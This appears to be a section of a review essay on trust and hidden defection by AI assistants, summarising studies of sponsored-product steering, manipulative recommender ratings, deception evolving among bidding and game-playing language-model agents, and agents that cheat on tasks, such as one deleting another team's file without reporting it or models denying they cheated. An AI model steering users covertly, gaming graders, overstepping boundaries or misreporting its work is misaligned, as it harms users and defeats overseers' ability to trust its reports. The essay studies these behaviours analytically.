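In the repeated games above, players saw their partners' moves for free. The results therefore show how people respond to conduct they can see, but not how much they would pay to see it. If trust means checking less, as Perret and colleagues propose, people who had to pay to see each move should check less often as a partner's good record grows. But they might also check less because they get bored or want to save money. It would be better evidence of trust if checking fell more with reliable partners than with unreliable ones.

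The payoffs in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment indicate how much checking people would need to do if moves were hidden. Two cooperators earn 30 each per round, and two defectors earn 17. A defector earns 37 against a cooperator, who gets nothing. Suppose a person checks each round with probability p, and defects for the rest of the match after discovering a defection. Cheating is then no better than cooperating for a partner that cares about its total payoff when

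p ≥ 0.2 × (37 − 30) / [0.8 × (30 − 17)]

which is about 13%. The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, multiplied by the chance that the match ends after a given round. The denominator is what the partner loses per round once the person stops cooperating, multiplied by the chance that there is another round. Since matches last five rounds on average, less than one check per match would be enough.

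However, the average across people can be misleading. If the 40% who appeared to cooperate unconditionally never checked, the others would have to check 35% of the time to make cheating unprofitable against a randomly chosen person. An experiment could test whether they check this often by hiding the AI's moves and charging people to see them.

It is hard to measure how often people verify chatbot answers, because users may click on a cited source without reading it carefully, or check the answer elsewhere without clicking. To learn whether users' checking habits reflect trust, researchers would need to record checks by the same users over time, with assistants of known accuracy. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) proposes experiments that vary how transparent AI systems are and how much people gain by verifying the systems' output.

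### Openness about identity and about conduct

Several experiments found that people cooperate less when they know they are dealing with a machine, although the effect varies between countries and may disappear when the players can talk. Seeing what the machine does may have the opposite effect, but the evidence for this is less direct. People responded to the moves of Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' bot, and Jiang and colleagues' selectors learned to prefer generous bots, but neither experiment compared people who could see a machine's actions with people who could not.

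Anwar and Georgalos describe an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler that varied how well human players could observe each other's moves. When players could talk before every round, 94 to 100% of them used lenient, forgiving strategies, regardless of how well they could observe moves. Conversation may therefore sustain cooperation even when actions are hard to see. Forgiveness helps honest partners recover from misunderstandings, but it also gives a deceptive machine more time to cheat.

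The results from Jiang and colleagues also show that openness about identity and openness about behaviour can depend on each other. Selectors saw the candidates' returns whether or not the bots were labelled, but only those who saw labels learned that bots were the better partners. A machine that behaves well therefore has a long-term incentive to reveal its identity, while one that behaves badly has an incentive to hide it. Participants in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment treated partners of unknown identity about as well as they treated humans, even though this reasoning would have made them suspicious of any partner that did not say what it was.

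## What recommenders and assistants are rewarded for doing unseen

The evolutionary models assume that hidden defection earns more when partners don't check, and that whatever earns more spreads. Neither assumption is obviously true of real recommenders and assistants. A company that steers its customers may lose more than it gains if they leave. Software's behaviour also depends on what developers train it for and what instructions the businesses that deploy it give it, rather than on copying more successful neighbours.

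### Recommenders that manipulate what they reveal

Brown and Nadendla (2020), in *On Stackelberg Signaling and Its Impact on Receiver's Trust*, modelled a recommender that has private information about several options and sends the user a rating of each. The user combines these ratings with their own opinions:

user's new estimate = α × (recommender's rating) + (1 − α) × (user's old estimate)

Here α, a number from 0 to 1, is the user's trust in the recommender. The user picks the option with the highest new estimate. The recommender knows the user's opinions and wants the user to pick the option it believes is best.

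Suppose the recommender privately rates a history book 8 and a thriller 5, while the reader expects 2 from the history book and 6 from the thriller. With α = 0.5, honest ratings give her new estimates of 5 and 5.5, so she picks the thriller. The recommender can get her to pick the history book by rating it above 9. Brown and Nadendla call any such misreport strategic manipulation. In this example, the recommender has a reason to do it whenever α is below 0.57. If the reader trusts the recommender completely, she picks the history book on honest ratings alone.

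That result holds because the recommender and the reader disagree only about which book is better. If a publisher paid the recommender a commission worth 4 on each thriller, the recommender would gain 9 from the thriller and 8 from the history book. A fully trusting reader who heard the truth would choose the history book, so the recommender would have to overrate the thriller to earn the commission. Each point of exaggeration moves the reader's estimate by α, so a trusting reader is the easiest to steer. This is why a trust-based defector waits until its partner trusts it before defecting.

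In the model, trust rises when the user's new estimate of the chosen option is higher than what they had expected from their own favourite, and falls when it is lower. Honesty can therefore reduce trust. For example, at α = 0.6, honest ratings lead the reader to choose the history book, which she now estimates at 5.6, less than the 6 she had expected from the thriller.

The rule compares two expectations and does not include whether she enjoyed the book. At α = 0.5, a recommender that rated the history book 11 would raise her estimate to 6.5 and gain trust by exaggerating. A real reader would notice if the book was dull but might never find out that the list had left out a better one.

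### Platforms that need honest data

Cen, Ilyas and Madry (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Trust in Recommendation*, give platforms a reason to restrain themselves. Recommenders learn from what users click and watch, and users change this behaviour when they distrust a platform. A Spotify listener may avoid "liking" a song because she doesn't want more by the same artist. Cen and colleagues say that a user trusts a platform if the user's best long-term strategy is always to do what suits them at the moment, without worrying about what the platform will infer. This definition concerns what users reveal, whereas Han and colleagues define trust by how often users check.

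One of their examples is a film service whose user sometimes wants a comedy and sometimes a drama. If the service assumes she has a single taste, it may recommend films that are half comedy and half drama, which she never wants. Or it may learn only her more common mood, in which case she does best to use it only when she is in that mood. Even if the service accounts for both moods, it has to guess which one she is in. If the moods are equally common and it recommends three films, an average of 1.5 will suit her. Letting her state her mood raises this to three, which doubles her payoff and the number of films she watches.

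In the other example, a user wants to hide a personal detail, such as her height, and skips anything that might reveal it. This makes all her recommendations worse. The platform can restore honest behaviour by showing her only items unrelated to that detail, although it then learns less about her.

Distrust hurts the platform in both cases because the user knows how it will respond to her behaviour. A customer who doesn't notice that an assistant is steering her has no reason to hide her preferences, and what she reveals can make the steering more effective. Neither example includes sponsors, so the platform benefits only from users' time or clicks. The platform's need for data therefore protects users more from practices they can see than from hidden commissions.

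### Assistants that serve a sponsor

Hidden favouritism existed before chatbots. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for promoting its own comparison-shopping service in search results and demoting its rivals. Assistants now carry advertising too. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google extended advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and they reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. This shows that companies have an incentive to steer users, but not that these ads change what the assistants recommend.

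Researchers have mostly tested such conflicts by writing a sponsorship arrangement into an assistant's instructions. In Wu and colleagues' study, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative 83% of the time. GPT-5.1 interrupted purchases to bring up a sponsored option 94% of the time.

Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. They ran each test 100 times on each model. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and a comparable one cost $500 to $700.

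| What the assistant did | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the sponsored flight | 47% | 53% |
| Brought up the sponsored flight when the user had asked to book another | 42% | 45% |
| After bringing it up, failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly | 72% | 69% |
| Promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress | 96% | 100% |

The open-weight models ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B on the first test. The figures for payday lenders come from a keyword search that would also count warnings against such loans, but a manual check of 30 replies suggested that this inflated the figures by less than 2%.

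The first attempt at this replication shows how easily an audit can go wrong. Another language model judged the replies. In one version, the judge could also see the assistant's private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors, so it counted them as disclosed. The measured rate of concealment was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study. In another version, the judge ran out of space before giving its verdict, and sponsored recommendations appeared to occur less than 5% of the time.

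Users can defend themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table. This reduced sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% among the open-weight models, and from 53.0% to zero for the two OpenAI models. In the trust models' terms, the checking cost ε is the effort of typing one sentence. But the user has to think of asking, and Maier and colleagues don't expect price comparison to solve the problem of harmful products such as payday loans.

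The assistants in these tests were following instructions from the business that deployed them. A business can therefore introduce hidden defection into all of its assistant's conversations at once, without waiting for the behaviour to evolve.

An advertisement can sway a model even when it is clearly labelled. In *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, Shryock (2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 medical cases written by physicians. A labelled drug ad raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. A patient who saw only the recommendation would not know that the ad had affected it.

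Gradual selection could still shape how assistants present ads. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare answers that differed only in where the ad appeared. Their judgments showed a trade-off between value to the advertiser and the user's experience. A company that kept whichever placement earned the most would tend to make its service worse for users, as the evolutionary models predict. It might not notice if it relied on automated tests, because the eight leading language models that judged the same pairs were unreliable substitutes for people.

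### Language models that compete for customers

Several experiments add competition, which these tests lack. In *Evolving Deception*, two language-model agents bid for a contract. Each has a private profile of its abilities and costs, and a client (GPT-4o) chooses between them using only their public statements. A separate auditor, also GPT-4o, compares the statements with the profiles. After a session, an agent reads the transcript, considers why it won or lost, and rewrites its own instructions. The experiment used 50 scenarios and six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max.

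When the instructions did not mention deception, one such revision raised the average win rate from 6% to 37%. The share of turns that contained deception rose from 48% to 63%. But the share of sessions in which agents made at least one false statement rose only from 88% to 94%, so learning to lie cannot explain most of the improvement. The agents may have learned to lie more convincingly, or to write better bids.

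The comparison with honesty is also weaker than it looks. The experimenters encouraged some agents to become more truthful, and Gemini then won every contract. These agents deceived in only about 40% of their turns, but Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without such guidance. *Evolving Deception* takes the increase to mean that honest bidding requires more elaborate rhetoric. But the paper defines the measure as a count of deceptive claims, so these agents were not bidding honestly.

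In nine new scenarios, Gemini and Qwen won every contract when they used strategies that had evolved with encouragement to deceive. Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won about six of the nine (67%). Unrevised agents won only one or two, so both kinds of strategy also worked well in scenarios other than those in which they had evolved.

*Evolving Deception* calls deception evolutionarily stable, but it didn't test whether a few honest agents could spread among deceivers. The client in the experiment also had no way to learn which bidders had lied, so honest bidders couldn't benefit from a good reputation.

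In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people, who each chose between two messages about each product, candidate or news story. One training method had the model imitate the winning messages. The other also had it predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages against the source material for false or misleading claims.

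| Share of messages judged false or misleading | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Trained on winning messages and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

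After training, one pitch for a watch case said it was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78. The models had been told to remain truthful. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's posts.

False claims don't seem to have been the main reason the trained models did better. Llama's social media posts won more often after training but contained less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly sold better, winning at most 50.5% of comparisons with the untrained model.

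Llama's pitches improved more, and El and Zou tested them on people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Only 2.6% of its pitches misrepresented the product. Even if all of those pitches won, and only half would have won without the misrepresentation, deception would have raised the overall win rate by just 1.3 percentage points. Unless GPT-4o missed many false claims, the rest of the 6.2-point margin above 50% must have come from something else. Training for sales can therefore increase deception as a by-product, even when deception contributes little to sales.

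### Whether deceiving improves faster than detecting

A lasting mixture of cooperators and deceivers requires detection to keep up with deception. Curvo (2025) suggests in *The Traitors* that language models may improve faster at deceiving than at detecting deception. In the paper's game, three traitors hide among seven faithful agents. Each night the traitors eliminate a faithful agent, and each day everyone discusses who the traitors are and votes to eliminate someone. The traitors win if they equal the faithful in number, and the faithful win if they eliminate all the traitors.

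Curvo ran ten games with each of three models. On average, 93% of GPT-4o's traitors survived, compared with 33% of those played by GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o's faithful agents cast only 10% of their votes against traitors, compared with about 55% for the other two models. A faithful agent voting at random on the first day would pick a traitor 37.5% of the time, so the discussions apparently led GPT-4o's agents away from the traitors.

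All agents in a game used the same model, so GPT-4o's traitors may have survived because they lied well or because the faithful agents were easy to fool. Playing GPT-4o's traitors against DeepSeek's faithful agents, and DeepSeek's traitors against GPT-4o's faithful agents, could separate these explanations. Curvo instructed the traitors to deceive, so the results don't show how often models would choose to. The agents also didn't learn from one game to the next.

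None of the three experiments shows that deception improves faster than detection. The client in *Evolving Deception* and the audience in El and Zou's study never changed, so only the senders could improve. McNally and Jackson's model had the same limitation when detection stayed fixed, and its predictions changed once cooperators could learn. A fair comparison would also require training the client on the auditor's findings, then testing both sides against new opponents.

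### A game in which permission to lie raised survival

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), agents survived more often when they had permission to lie. The experiment used 20 agents running GPT-5-mini in a network, each with about five neighbours. Over up to 40 turns, the agents built industry and weapons, could attack their neighbours, and consumed a shared natural resource. If the resource ran out, everyone lost. Agents could announce whom they would attack next, and the researchers counted an announcement as a lie if it did not match the agent's next move.

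| | Agents surviving, no permission to lie | Agents surviving, permission to lie | Resource left, no permission to lie | Resource left, permission to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record of neighbours' past honesty | 26% | 40% | 40% | 46% |
| With such a record | 32% | 47% | 54% | 61% |

This is weak evidence that deception sustains cooperation. Attacks also rose, from 312–321 per run to about 345, so the agents did not survive by becoming more peaceful. When agents could not make announcements, 65% survived, more than in any of the four conditions in the table. Announcements lowered individual agents' chances of survival, and permission to lie reversed part of that drop, but announcements also made the resource less likely to run out.

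Most of the lies also differed from the hidden defection in the evolutionary models. The share of false announcements rose from 44% to 65% with permission, mainly because agents more often named one target and attacked another. Many of the other false announcements were threats that agents did not carry out. Promises of peace followed by an attack, the closest equivalent to a defector passing for a cooperator, made up at most about 2% of announcements. Some false announcements may not have been lies, since an agent could change its plan after seeing its neighbours' latest strength.

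The researchers had also misled the agents by telling them that green energy would help the resource regenerate, when it could only slow the resource's depletion. Agents in every condition were told this, so it cannot by itself explain why permission to lie made a difference. But it may have affected how agents weighed conserving the resource against fighting, so the result might not hold for agents who understood their situation. The agents' instructions also stayed the same throughout, so the game shows the results of existing behaviour but not which behaviour would spread.

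### How often current agents cheat

Evidence about current models comes mainly from tests of agents doing ordinary work. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures, among other things, how often agents cheat to complete a task. Each model faces 25 scenarios, with five repetitions of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

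| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, which makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the test without improving its conduct elsewhere. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the concern in its title, but a test of ordinary tasks can't show whether the same models would cheat when more was at stake.

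*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when the testers asked. Asking an agent about its conduct is one of the easiest ways to check it, but these results suggest that an overseer would also need an independent record of what the agent did.

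An agent may also finish without reporting a problem, as the one that deleted the shared file did. Under the definition used for the evolutionary models, an omission like this is deception if it makes bad work pass for good work and the agent is rewarded for that. The agent may also gain nothing from the omission, in which case it doesn't meet the definition.

### Selection that developers control

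Training rewards some hidden conduct. Suppose a developer gives a model a reward of 1 for each task that appears complete and 0 for a failure or a detected cheat. A model that can honestly complete 60% of its tasks earns more by cheating only if the grader misses more than 60% of cheats, but a model that can honestly complete only 10% earns more by cheating if the grader misses more than 10%. The pressure to cheat is therefore strongest on tasks that are too hard for the model, which may also be the hardest to grade.

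Unlike the agents in the evolutionary models, a developer can change the reward. It can penalise cheating more heavily, improve the grader, or refuse to release a model that scores well by cheating. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% in Gray Swan's test suggests that competition does not push all developers to the same level of misconduct. Developers' choices probably explain part of that difference, although ability may matter too. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a developer's general attitude to cheating can't be the whole explanation.

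Developers can also change an assistant's behaviour in millions of conversations overnight by replacing the model, so deception doesn't first have to spread from a few deceivers among cooperators. The evolutionary models' payoff comparisons help show when a company would gain from deception, but their probabilities of deceivers taking over a population don't predict when the company would switch to it.

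Deliberate selection can favour deception as well. A business that earns commissions may instruct its assistant to recommend sponsored products because customers don't notice the steering. Wu et al. and Maier et al. showed that many models follow such instructions, so hidden defection can occur, but their results don't show how many businesses give them. None of the experiments followed a commercial assistant over time to see whether steering increased because it earned more.

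A developer that wants honest assistants can select only for conduct it measures. If its grader checks whether a task looks finished but not what the agent left out of its report, training can reward the agent for not reporting problems, even though nobody intended it.
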